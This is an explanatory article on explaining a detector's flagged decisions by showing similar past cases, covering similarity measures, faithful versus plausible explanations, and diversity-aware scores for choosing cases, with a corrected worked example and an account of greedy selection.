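# Explaining a flagged decision by showing similar past cases

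## What it means to explain a flag by showing past cases

An example-based explanation, also called a case-based explanation, explains a single automatic decision by showing real past cases similar to the one being decided. It is one of several ways to explain the output of a machine learning system whose inner workings are too complicated for anyone to follow. Others include lists of the features that counted most, simplified rules, and descriptions of what would have changed the outcome. Researchers have tried example-based explanations for fraud alerts at a bank, rumours on social media and medical diagnoses.

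Suppose a bank's software holds a transfer of €4,800 to a payee the customer added that morning. The customer has rarely sent anyone so much. An analyst has to release the money or block it, and the screen shows three earlier payments, A, B and C, each a fairly large sum to a new payee. Investigators found that A and B were fraud, but nobody has yet established whether C was. The analyst can easily see that these payments resemble the held transfer, but it is much harder to tell whether the resemblance had anything to do with the software's decision. Most of the disagreement about this kind of explanation starts with that question.

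### From a score to three past payments

The software in the example is a detector, a classifier that scores each input and flags those that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.90 and the transfer scores 0.93, the detector flags it. A wrong flag is called a false alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also raises more false alarms.

A single threshold is rarely enough for a bank. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) describes a system with two thresholds, where low scores lead to automatic approval, high scores lead to automatic blocking, and scores in between go to an analyst. Staff time also limits how many alerts can be reviewed. The card-fraud system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) raised 100 alerts a day, a number its operators set because of cost and work organisation.

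An analyst can't tell from a score of 0.93 why the detector flagged a case. Many of the best detectors are large neural networks or combinations of many decision trees. These are black boxes, meaning that a person who followed their arithmetic step by step would still not find a reason in the ordinary sense.

To explain a flag by example, the bank needs a store of past cases (the case base) and a way to measure how far each of them lies from the query, which is the flagged input whose explanation the analyst wants. A computer first turns every case into a list of numbers. These may be plain features such as the amount and the hour. They may also form an embedding, a list computed so that similar cases lie close together. The computer then compares the query's list $q$ with each stored list $c$, usually in one of two ways:

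$$d(q,c)=\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i-c_i)^2} \qquad\qquad \cos(q,c)=\frac{\sum_i q_i c_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The formula on the left is Euclidean distance, or straight-line distance. The one on the right is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow from zero and compares the arrows' directions. It equals 1 when two arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths, and falls as they diverge. Picking the $k$ closest cases is called a k-nearest-neighbour search.

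In a toy version, each payment has two numbers, one for how unusual the amount is and one for how new the payee is. The held transfer is (0.8, 0.6), and the case base contains five earlier payments, all of which the detector flagged.

| Stored payment | Numbers | Distance to query | Cosine similarity | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.99 | fraud |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 0.96 | fraud |
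| C | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.42 | 0.91 | nothing yet |
| D | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.50 | 1.00 | genuine |
| E | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.76 | 0.68 | fraud |

For A, the distance is the square root of 0.1² + 0.1², or about 0.14. With $k=3$, Euclidean distance picks A, B and C, the three payments on the analyst's screen. Cosine similarity picks D, A and B. It ranks D first because D's numbers are exactly half the query's, so the two arrows point the same way. The choice of measure can change how an analyst handles the same transfer flagged by the same detector. An analyst who sees two frauds and an open case may well block the transfer, while one who sees D, a false alarm, at the top of the list has some reason to phone the customer first.

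Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in their survey, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, that people often cannot tell why a system counted two cases as similar. For example, a person shown two objects that are both red and round may think the system matched them by colour when it relied on shape.

### Transparency and justification

People want at least two different things from an explanation. *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt, 2008) lists five goals, taken from a 2005 framework that Cassens and Aamodt helped draw up. The two that matter for a flag are transparency, which means explaining how the system reached its answer, and justification, which means explaining why the answer is a good one. The other three (explaining why a question matters, explaining what a concept means, and teaching the user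 about the domain) have little bearing on a flag.

A transparent explanation of the held transfer might be that the new payee pushed the score from 0.40 to 0.93, while a justification might be that most payments of this kind have turned out to be fraud. The justification could be true and useful to the analyst even if the detector never compared the transfer with anything. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues think justification is often better, since a trace of the reasoning steps may not be enough for the user and can even do harm. In *myEACBR*, Lillehaug, Roth-Berghofer and Kofod-Petersen write that transparency is typically for experts and justification for everyone else.

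The distinction caused less trouble in case-based reasoning, where explanation by precedent began. In this branch of artificial intelligence, a program solves a new problem by recalling how an old one was solved. López de Mántaras and co-authors trace much of the field's inspiration to research on human memory, such as Roger Schank's work of 1982. The program retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution, revises the solution if it does not fit and retains the result for next time. Because the precedent produces the answer, it can show both how the program reached that answer and why the answer is reasonable. For example, the CREEK system of Kofod-Petersen and colleagues, which researchers tried out in an experimental setting for hospital wards, recognised a situation by matching it with a stored one that had the same nurse, the same roles and nearly the same time of day. When CREEK displays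 those links, the user sees how it arrived at the match. When it also displays that it rates 10:02 and 10:40 as 95% similar, given the range of times it covers, the user sees why the match is reasonable.

A neural network that scores payments does not look up old payments when a new one comes in. Researchers who want to explain it by example therefore add a separate retrieval step, borrowed from case-based reasoning. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) proposed one such system in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) surveyed 1,102 papers to find scattered work of this sort. They call a neural network and its attached case-based reasoner "twins". In a twin system, payments A and B can justify the flag without having played any part in producing it.

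In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) makes a similar distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding the mechanism by which a model works. Post-hoc explanations give useful information about a decision after the fact, often without showing how the model works. Explanation by example is post-hoc. Lipton gives the example of a tumour that a model classifies as malignant because, to the model, it looks much like certain other tumours. Doctors do something comparable when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

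The phrase "to the model" matters in that illustration because the procedure Lipton describes, which goes back to a 1999 proposal by Rich Caruana and colleagues, uses the trained network to measure similarity rather than how alike the cases look to a person. It runs each case through the network, takes the activity of the hidden layers as the list of numbers, and finds the nearest neighbours among those lists. Because the neighbours depend on what the network has learned, they carry at least some information about it. That puts the method somewhere between the two goals, and how far it gets towards transparency has to be tested.

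Microsoft's design guidance for AI products says that showing similar examples can help users quickly understand the system's reasoning, predict its behaviour and troubleshoot it. These benefits depend on the examples being faithful, meaning that they reflect how the detector reached its decision. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Lipton warns that tuning explanations to please their audience may produce ones that are plausible but misleading, and compares them to officials' claims that admissions decisions were based on "leadership" or "originality", when those words often disguise discrimination by race or sex.

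### What the detector decided and what an investigation found

A stored case can have a detector label, which records what the detector decided, and a verdict, which records what any later investigation found. Payments C and D both have the label "flagged", but only D has a verdict, which is "genuine".

Similar past cases support different conclusions depending on whether investigators or the detector labeled them. Three similar payments that investigators confirmed as fraud are evidence that flags of this sort tend to be right. If the payments were only flagged by the detector, they show that it treats such payments consistently, which even a very bad detector might do. A screen that lets the analyst mistake the detector's flags for investigators' verdicts therefore presents the detector's own output as evidence that it is accurate.

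Existing systems differ in whether the past cases they show need verified labels. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, built a system for analysts at a large Dutch bank, using past transactions whose true class was known. Their display colours each neighbour by its verdict, so a cluster of false alarms around the query suggests that the new alert is false too. For fields such as money laundering, where many cases never get a verdict, they recommend a separate colour for unverified cases. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic and Diverse Explanations for Streaming Rumour Graphs*, explain a rumour on social media by showing rumours that a detector picked out earlier, which requires only the detector's labels.

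Settling for labels makes practical sense because verdicts come late. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a bank typically learns that a card payment was fraudulent days or weeks afterwards, when the customer complains, and in medicine the truth can take months or years to emerge. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in one working system, the bank had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and took a week to ten days to block the large majority. Fraud schemes change, so the most recent cases may be the best match for a new query, but they are also the least likely to have a verdict.

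Some cases never get a verdict. Investigators can check only a limited number of alerts. A payment that raised no alert stays unlabelled unless the customer reports it, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely read their statements. Deng stresses that the bank's own actions also affect what it can learn. For instance, a payment that the bank blocked will never lead to a chargeback. Verdicts are therefore concentrated among cases that the detector flagged and somebody had time to examine, which limits the evidence that a case base can offer against a flag.

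### Three readers

The analyst has to decide about this transfer today, with many other alerts waiting. Evidence on whether the flag is right helps most, and Weerts and colleagues say their display is meant to provide it. The verdicts on A, B and D probably matter more to the analyst than the detector's inner workings. Transparency is still of some use, because a flag that rests on something irrelevant deserves less weight, however bad the neighbouring payments look.

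The customer whose money is stuck wants to know what to dispute. Lipton, writing about European rules on automated decisions, concludes that an explanation useful to the affected person must set out clear reasoning based on claims that could prove false, and must give the person a way to contest those claims and have the decision changed. Three strangers' payments do this badly. The customer can answer that the payee is a builder and the sum a deposit, but has no way of knowing whether that difference would have moved the score. (The bank would also have to strip the payments of anything that identifies the people who made them.)

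Developers read explanations to find faults. Nguyen and colleagues say that a main reason to explain detected rumours is to let people assess a detector's accuracy and see where to improve it. *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake's survey of how researchers have tested explanations in case-based reasoning (CBR), also connects transparency with diagnosing problems and guiding repairs. A plausible but unfaithful set of cases is harmful here because it can hide a fault. For example, if a detector had come to rely on a quirk in how one branch records the time of day, neighbours chosen by amount and payee would still look sensible, and the developer would move on without fixing the fault.

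### The views in dispute

Few researchers defend simply showing the nearest neighbour. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, reported shortcomings in this practice and argued for choosing cases by how useful they are in forming an explanation. Researchers disagree about what makes a case useful. Some hold that a few past cases are enough if they resemble the query and differ from one another, regardless of what happened inside the detector. Others reply that the detector must also have treated the cases in much the same way as it treated the query. A stricter group accepts only training cases that made the detector score the query as it did. Some critics reject the whole approach for most detectors because, they argue, cases are the wrong kind of explanation for a system that does not reason from cases.

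## The view that similar and varied past cases are enough

Nguyen and colleagues, whose system explains rumours on social media, argue that a system can choose good explanatory cases without looking inside the detector. Their detector searches a network of users, tweets, hashtags and links and flags parts of it as rumours. The system stores each flagged part as a case, and explains a new rumour by showing a few past ones that are similar to it but differ from one another.

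In one illustration, a user with 10,000 followers tweets a link to a year-old article, and a friend added the day before soon retweets it. The reader sees earlier rumours that share some of these features and can work out the pattern of a well-known account whose new friend quickly passes on old news. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to fraud in *Example-based explanations for streaming fraud detection on graphs*.

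### Reasons for leaving the detector closed

Companies routinely retrain their detectors because the world and their users change. Many explanation methods describe one model's decision boundary, the line between inputs it flags and inputs it lets through. When the model changes, the description is out of date. Suppose the customer with the held transfer complains three months later, after the bank has replaced the detector twice. The version that flagged the transfer may no longer be running, but payments A and B are still on file and still resemble the transfer.

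Queries to the detector can also be costly. A common way to find the boundary is to make up many variants of an input and run the detector on each, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that some models need minutes or even hours for a single prediction. At two minutes each, a method that needed 1,000 predictions would take more than 33 hours to explain one flag. Sometimes the person who wants the explanation can't run the model at all, for lack of the right software or hardware. (A payment detector that has to decide while the customer waits is much cheaper to query, so cost matters less at a bank.)

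They also have reasons for preferring cases to other explanations. People spread rumours in ways that are hard to reduce to rules, and a list of features leaves out how a rumour travelled from one account to the next. Real cases can also convince decision-makers, as case studies do. Several varied cases are better than one, they argue, because at least one is then more likely to match what the reader cares about, and because variety helps people generalise.

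Nguyen and colleagues did not test that last claim on readers, but psychologists have tested something close to it. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) told 184 people that three kinds of living thing shared an unfamiliar biological property, and asked how likely it was that everything in a wider category had it. Some sets were varied, such as dogs, rats and whales for mammals, while others were narrow, such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. On a scale from 1 to 7, average ratings were 5.08 for the varied sets and 4.48 for the narrow ones. The gap was wider among people who believed somebody had chosen the examples to show variety than among those who believed a student had found them by opening a book at random. Even in the first group, around 30% showed little or no effect of variety.

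This supports the argument only in part. The experimenters attached the properties to the animals at random, so no answer was correct, and the ratings measure how far people were willing to generalise, not how accurately. An analyst who sees three very different payments to new payees may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the detector flags every large payment to a new payee.

Evidence on learning is more encouraging about accuracy, at least in the long run. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) conclude in their review, *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, that varied examples make learning harder at first but eventually lead to more general and robust performance. The review draws on more than 150 studies in fields that include language learning, movement and face recognition, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability* (2022). An analyst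 who looks at three cases for a minute is still at the start of learning, when variety is a handicap, but a developer who reads hundreds of explanations over several months is more likely to benefit.

Nguyen and colleagues concede to their critics that the cases they show need not have played any part in the new decision. They write that even when a past rumour closely resembles the query, it is not obvious how far the detector applied the same reasoning to both, or which features led it to flag them.

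This matters because two detectors can flag the same payments for different reasons. One might flag transfers because the payee is new and the other because the amount is unusual, and both could flag the held transfer and payments A to E. A method that looks only at the payments would show the analyst the same three cases for either detector, so the analyst couldn't tell from them which one the bank is running. The advantage over retraining has the same cause, since an explanation that stays the same when the bank replaces its detector can't contain anything specific to the old one.

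Nguyen and colleagues also count it as an advantage that their explanations are free of the model's bias, but that doesn't help a developer who is looking for the bias. So the argument is strongest for justification, and even there it holds only if investigators have checked the stored cases.

### Scoring a set of cases

Nguyen and colleagues set three criteria for the cases in an explanation:

- **Similarity:** each case should resemble the query.
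- **Diversity:** the cases should not all have the same structure or repeat the same information.
- **Conciseness:** there should be few of them.

The criteria conflict because the cases closest to a query are often close to one another too. Conciseness is the easiest to handle, by limiting the number of cases to $k$. For the other two, Nguyen and colleagues define a utility score that measures how good an explanation a whole set of cases would be, and look for the set with the highest score.

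Before scoring, the system discards any past case $s$ whose similarity to the query $q$, written $\mathrm{sim}(s,q)$, is below a threshold $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It can use any similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The paper's worked example uses the share of entities and relations that match. One past rumour, $s_3$, has five entities and five relations in common with the query, while two entities and four relations differ, so its similarity is 10/16, or 0.625.

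The simplest of their three scores is the content-based utility:

$$\mu_C(S)=2\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{sim}(s,q)\;-\;\lambda_1\sum_{s\in S}\;\sum_{\substack{s'\in S\\ s'\neq s}}\mathrm{sim}(s,s')$$

$S$ is the set of cases under consideration. The first sum adds up each case's similarity to the query. The double sum adds up the cases' similarity to each other, and the weight $\lambda_1$ (lambda) sets how heavily that counts against the set. The double sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts the similarity between $s_2$ and $s_3$ twice, as $(s_2, s_3)$ and as $(s_3, s_2)$.

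What matters in building a set is how much the score changes when one more case $x$ joins it. The first term grows by $2\,\mathrm{sim}(x,q)$. The double sum grows by $\mathrm{sim}(x,s)$ and $\mathrm{sim}(s,x)$ for every case $s$ already there, and these two are equal. The gain is therefore

$$\mu_C(S\cup\{x\})-\mu_C(S)=2\,\mathrm{sim}(x,q)-2\lambda_1\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{sim}(x,s)$$

A new case is worth adding if its similarity to the query is greater than the weighted sum of its similarities to the cases already chosen.

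Two properties of the score can be read off this formula. A score is monotone if adding a case never lowers it, so that $\mu(S)\le\mu(T)$ whenever $T$ contains every case in $S$. It is submodular if adding a case to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set within it:

$$\mu(S\cup\{x\})-\mu(S)\;\ge\;\mu(T\cup\{x\})-\mu(T)\quad\text{for } S\subseteq T,\ x\notin T$$

This is the idea of diminishing returns. When a score has both properties, a simple method that adds the best remaining case at each step is certain to reach about 63% of the highest possible score.

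Nguyen and colleagues state that all their scores have both properties but leave out the proofs for lack of space. Submodularity is easy to confirm for the content-based score. A larger set has more cases for $x$ to resemble, so the amount subtracted can only grow.

Monotonicity holds only if $\lambda_1$ is small enough, and the paper caps it at $\gamma$ divided by the largest total similarity that any one case has to the others. Every candidate's similarity to the query is at least $\gamma$, and under this cap its weighted similarity to the other cases is at most $\gamma$, so the gain from adding it can't be negative.

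### The paper's example, recomputed

The example compares two possible explanations, each with two cases. The similarity to the query is 0.273 for $s_2$ and 0.625 for both $s_3$ and $s_4$. The cases $s_3$ and $s_4$ have a similarity of 1 to each other, which makes them duplicates under this measure, while $s_2$ and $s_3$ have a similarity of 0.467. The paper sets $\lambda_1=1$ and reports 1.5 for the duplicates $s_3$ and $s_4$, and 1.58 for the varied pair $s_2$ and $s_3$, which is the preferred explanation.

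The printed arithmetic multiplies the pair similarity by itself, but the formula adds it to itself. The amount subtracted should be 1 + 1 = 2 for the duplicates, not 1 × 1, and 0.467 + 0.467 = 0.934 for the varied pair, not 0.467 × 0.467. The results are then 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 for the duplicates and 1.796 − 0.934 = 0.862 for the varied pair.

The varied pair still scores higher, by a larger margin than in the paper. But $s_3$ alone scores 2 × 0.625 = 1.25, which is higher than either pair. At this weight, adding any second case lowers the score, so the score isn't monotone.

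The next table gives each set's score at three weights. The paper doesn't print the similarity between $s_2$ and $s_4$, which is needed to score the set of all three. The table uses an assumed value of 0.467 because $s_4$ matches $s_3$ exactly.

| Set | Score | $\lambda_1=0.18$ | $\lambda_1=0.6$ | $\lambda_1=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_3$ alone | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $s_3$ and $s_4$ (duplicates) | $2.5-2\lambda_1$ | 2.14 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
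| $s_3$ and $s_2$ (varied) | $1.796-0.934\lambda_1$ | 1.63 | 1.24 | 0.86 |
| all three | $3.046-3.868\lambda_1$ | 2.35 | 0.73 | −0.82 |

The varied pair scores higher than the duplicates only when $\lambda_1$ is above about 0.66. But adding $s_2$ to $s_3$ stops raising the score at about 0.585, and adding $s_4$ to $s_3$ stops raising it at 0.625, so $s_3$ alone scores higher than either pair once $\lambda_1$ passes 0.66. If the explanation may contain at most two cases, the duplicates score best below 0.625 and $s_3$ alone scores best above it. The varied pair can score best only if the explanation must contain exactly two cases.

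The conflict is worse when all three cases are considered. Adding $s_2$ to $s_3$ and $s_4$ raises the score only if the weight $\lambda_1$ is below about 0.29, and the paper's own limit is stricter. For $s_2$ to be a candidate, $\gamma$ can be at most 0.273. The total similarity of $s_3$ to the other two is 1.467, so $\lambda_1$ can be at most 0.273/1.467, or about 0.19. The example uses a weight of 1, more than five times that limit. A weight within the limit restores the guarantee, but the duplicates then score highest.

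Variety and monotonicity don't always conflict. They do in the example because $s_2$ resembles the query much less than $s_4$ does. If the similarity of $s_2$ to the query were 0.6 and everything else stayed the same, the varied pair would score higher at any weight above about 0.05, and with a threshold of 0.6 the limit would be about 0.41. Using the content-based score to favor variety is therefore safe only among cases that are nearly equal in relevance.

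The threshold can determine which cases are shown before the weight has any effect. With $\gamma$ set at 0.3, $s_2$ is not a candidate, and neither is $s_1$, the fourth past rumour in the example, which has a similarity of only 0.238. The system can then show only one case or two copies of it.

### Variety within a case

The second score in the paper, the modality-based utility, depends on the kinds of thing a case contains. A modality is a type of entity, such as user, tweet, hashtag or link. Nguyen and colleagues measure how well a case $s$ covers the modalities with

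$$\mathrm{cov}_\alpha(s)=\sum_{a:\ \mathrm{dist}(a,s)\le\delta}\alpha^{\mathrm{dist}(a,s)}$$

For each modality $a$, $\mathrm{dist}(a,s)$ is the distance, defined as 1 minus similarity, from the case to the nearest entity of that type in the network. If the case contains such an entity, the distance is 0. The cut-off $\delta$ (delta) excludes modalities that are too far away, and the decay factor $\alpha$ (alpha), between 0 and 1, makes distant ones count for less. For example, a case might contain users, tweets and a hashtag but no link, with the nearest link at distance 0.4. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\delta=0.5$, its coverage is $1+1+1+0.5^{0.4}$, or about 3.76.

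The utility of a set is then

$$\mu_M(S)=\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{sim}(s,q)+\lambda_2\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{sim}(s,q)\,\mathrm{cov}_\alpha(s)=\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{sim}(s,q)\,\bigl(1+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{cov}_\alpha(s)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_2$ sets how much coverage counts. The right-hand version shows that this is a plain sum over cases. Each case has a fixed value that doesn't depend on what else is in the set, so the gain from adding $s_4$ is the same whether or not its duplicate $s_3$ is already there. The score is monotone and submodular, but only trivially, because returns never diminish. It favours cases that each contain many kinds of thing, and it does nothing to stop them from being the same case several times over.

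In the worked example, $s_2$ would rank above $s_4$ only if its bracket $(1+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{cov}_\alpha)$ were more than 2.29 times as large as that of $s_4$. If $\lambda_2$ is 1 and $s_4$ has a coverage of 2, $s_2$ needs a coverage of nearly 5.9.

The hybrid utility is the sum of the two scores, $\mu(S)=\mu_C(S)+\mu_M(S)$. This restores the penalty for similar cases, but relevance now counts three times instead of twice as in the content-based score, so the penalty is weaker relative to relevance. Even with $\lambda_2$ at zero, the varied pair in the example needs a $\lambda_1$ of about 0.99 to outscore the duplicates. At that value, $s_3$ alone again scores higher than either pair.

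### Other ways to reward variety

Duplicates are a practical problem in large datasets. *apricot* (Schreiber, Bilmes and Noble, 2019), which describes a software package for picking representative examples, cites a count of almost 800 nearly identical images in one popular image collection. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for explaining classifiers with training examples, shows how this problem affects explanations. For one spam message, an older method returned four texts that were very similar to each other. A reader could learn from them only that people had labelled similar texts as spam.

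The score that Schreiber and colleagues call facility location deals with duplicates in a different way. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. If $Y$ is the whole store of cases and $S$ the chosen set, the score is

$$f(S)=\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{s\in S}\mathrm{sim}(s,y)$$

Each stored case $y$ contributes to the total its similarity to the chosen case most like it. Adding a duplicate of a chosen case changes none of these similarities, so it leaves the total unchanged.

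If the store holds only the three cases in the example, $s_3$ alone scores 1 for itself, 1 for $s_4$ and 0.467 for $s_2$, or 2.467 in all. Adding $s_4$ changes nothing, while adding $s_2$ brings the total to 3, a gain of 0.533. When similarities are never negative, the score is always monotone and submodular. It has no tunable weight that could make the guarantee fail.

The method has two drawbacks. The computer has to store the similarity between every pair of cases, a trillion numbers for a million cases. The formula also doesn't include the query, so a bank that applied it to its whole case base would get a representative sample of past payments, most of them irrelevant to the held transfer. The obvious remedy is to filter by similarity to the query first, which also leaves far fewer similarities to store. Another is to multiply each stored case's contribution by its similarity to the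 query. In the example, $s_2$ then adds 0.146 and $s_4$ still adds nothing.

*LOOKOUT on Time-Evolving Graphs* (Gupta, Eswaran and colleagues, 2017) uses a coverage score of this type to explain anomalies from any detector, although it selects scatter plots rather than past cases. Each anomaly contributes only its highest score among the chosen plots, so a second plot in which the same anomalies stand out adds little.

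Max-sum diversification is closer to the content-based score. Borodin, Jain and colleagues (2012) study it in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates*, with search results as one of the uses in mind. It adds the quality of a set, $f(S)$, to the distances between its members:

$$f(S)+\lambda\sum_{\{u,v\}\subseteq S}d(u,v)$$

Suppose that quality is total similarity to the query and that distance is 1 minus similarity. A set of $k$ cases has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so its total distance is that number minus its total pair similarity. The number of pairs is the same for every set of size $k$, so this score ranks those sets exactly as the content-based score does at the same weight. In the example, the varied pair again scores higher when the weight is above 0.66.

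Adding a case never lowers the max-sum score, whatever the weight, because distances can't be negative. At a weight of 1, $s_3$ alone scores 0.625, the duplicates 1.25 and the varied pair 1.431. Much of the trouble in the rumour example therefore comes from penalising similarity, when rewarding distance would have expressed the same preference. The distance bonus isn't submodular, because a new case adds more distance when the set is larger, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply. Borodin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, at least half of the best score, for distances that obey the triangle inequality (going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly).

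The effect of the weight in a max-sum score also depends on how many cases the explanation includes. Three cases form three pairs, but ten cases form 45, so a weight that balances relevance and variety in a set of three will let variety dominate in a set of ten. The content-based score has the same problem. Nematov and colleagues avoid it by using the average similarity between pairs, and they also set a similarity threshold to keep out near-identical examples. They found that the weight on diversity made little difference as long as it wasn't zero, which suggests that the threshold may have produced much of the variety. In the rumour example, a ban on pairs with a similarity above 0.9 would remove $s_4$ and leave the varied pair without the need to choose a weight.

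Maximal Marginal Relevance, an older rule from document search, also avoids summing over pairs of cases. As Borodin and colleagues describe it, the rule picks cases one at a time and subtracts from each candidate's score only its similarity to the closest case already chosen. A tenth case that slightly resembles each of the other nine is therefore penalized for only one of those resemblances.

*Sub-SA* (2024), which comes from work on choosing examples for language models, selects examples for people to label. Its score has almost the same form as the content-based score, with a factor of 2 on relevance and a penalty weight of 1, but relevance means similarity to the whole pool of examples. Since the pool includes the examples already chosen, a new example's similarity to the pool is always at least as large as its similarity to the chosen ones, so the gain can't be negative. With the rumour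 score, the gain can be negative because a case can resemble its neighbours far more than it resembles the query.

*KITE* (2025) picks examples for a language model's prompt by combining relevance to the query with a diversity term, $\log\det(K_S+\beta I)$. Here $K_S$ is the table of similarities among the chosen examples, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $I$ is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, $\det$, shrinks as the rows of a table become more alike.

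These scores give quite different answers about which case should join $s_3$:

| Score | Gain from the duplicate $s_4$ | Gain from the varied case $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based, $\lambda_1=1$ | −0.75 | −0.39 |
| Modality-based, $\lambda_2=0$ | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Facility location | 0 | 0.53 |
| Facility location, weighted by similarity to the query | 0 | 0.15 |
| Max-sum, $\lambda=1$ | 0.63 | 0.81 |
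| Log-determinant term alone, $\beta=1$ | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Selecting for variety can also bring in odd cases. A payment with a mistyped amount lies far from every other payment, so a score that adds up distances will tend to favour it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) warn of this in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* and prefer facility location, where a case that resembles no other represents little besides itself.

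Their experiment is one of the few direct comparisons of such rules. Using three small language models and 1,000 test inputs, they chose ten training examples to explain each output. They measured how well a weighted mix of the ten could reconstruct the test input's gradient, the direction in which training on that input would move the model's internal settings. The result is in decibels, where 0 means the examples are no better than using none and each additional 10 means a tenfold smaller squared error.

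Choosing the ten examples that shared the most words with the test input scored 22.2, while choosing at random scored −2.6. A version of the AIDE rule, with its bonus for average dissimilarity, scored 22.1, which was no improvement. When Schoenegger and Roth combined word overlap and facility location in equal parts, the score rose to 30.0. Facility location alone, applied to the 100 examples with the most word overlap, scored 15.5.

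Variety therefore helped when the examples were also close to the query, but did harm when it replaced closeness. The gain was large for sets of five or ten examples but small for a single example and for sets of 25. The comparison does not purely test choosing cases without looking inside the model, because Schoenegger and Roth used the model's gradients to decide which examples represented which others. They also caution that a high score doesn't make an explanation faithful, and they did not test whether readers found the more varied sets more useful.

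## How the best few cases are found quickly

Scoring every possible set of cases would take too long. A case base of 10,000 past payments contains about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ sets of five, and a computer that scored a million sets a second would need more than 26,000 years to score them all. Finding the best set is NP-hard for submodular scores in general, which means that no known exact method stays fast enough as the case base grows. Systems therefore use methods that find a set provably not much worse than the best one.

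### Greedy selection

The standard method is greedy selection. As Nguyen and colleagues use it, it works as follows:

1. Drop the cases below the similarity threshold $\gamma$, and start with an empty set.
2. For each remaining case, compute how much the score would rise if that case joined the set.
3. Add the case with the largest rise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has $k$ cases.

With 10,000 candidates and five places, this takes 10,000 + 9,999 + 9,998 + 9,997 + 9,996 = 49,990 evaluations.

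Greedy selection may not find the best set. Suppose the held transfer has six unusual features, numbered 1 to 6, and a set of past payments scores one point for each feature that appears in at least one of them. Payment X has features 1, 2, 4 and 5, payment Y has 1, 2 and 3, and payment Z has 4, 5 and 6. If there is room for two payments, greedy selection takes X first because it scores the most, with four points. Adding Y or Z brings the total to five, but Y and Z together would have scored six.

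The loss has a limit, though. Write $f(S)$ for the score of the current set and OPT for the best score that any $k$ cases can reach. If all $k$ cases of the best set joined $S$ at once, the score would be at least OPT, because adding cases never lowers it. Together they would close the whole gap between $f(S)$ and OPT. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them would close a $k$-th of it. Greedy selection adds the case with the largest gain, so every step closes at least a $k$-th of what remains. After $k$ steps,

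$$\mathrm{OPT}-f(S_k)\;\le\;\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\mathrm{OPT}\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{e}\,\mathrm{OPT}$$

Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 75% of the best score when choosing two cases, and it reached 83% in the example. The guarantee is 67% for five cases and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for large sets. Dütting, Fusco and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistent Submodular Maximization* that guaranteeing more than 63% for every score of this kind is NP-hard.

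The argument requires a score that is zero for the empty set, monotone and submodular. The limit on $\lambda_1$ that keeps the content-based score monotone shrinks as the case base grows, because every extra case adds to the total similarity in its denominator. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 10,000 candidates have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another, the limit is 0.5/5,000, or about 0.0001, and variety hardly affects the score. But the proof only involves sets of up to $2k-1$ cases, so for an explanation with five cases, any weight up to $\gamma/8$, or about 0.06, is small enough. At that limit, a duplicate of a chosen case counts as if it were 0.06 less similar to the query, which is still a mild penalty.

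The modality-based score is much easier to maximise. It is a plain sum over cases, so taking the $k$ cases with the highest values gives exactly the best set.

### Lazy greedy selection

Much of the work in greedy selection is unnecessary. Because of diminishing returns, a case's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. Lazy greedy selection keeps the candidates in a queue, ordered by their most recently computed gains, highest first. In each round it recomputes the gain of the case at the front and returns that case to its new place in the queue. It selects a case once its freshly computed gain is at least as high as every other gain in the queue.

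In the example, Y and Z both had a gain of 3 in the first round. After X is added to the set, their recomputed gains are both 1. If the next payment in the queue has an old gain of 1, neither it nor any payment behind it can have a gain above 1, so the search stops without recomputing theirs. This method chooses the same cases as ordinary greedy selection, except possibly when gains are tied.

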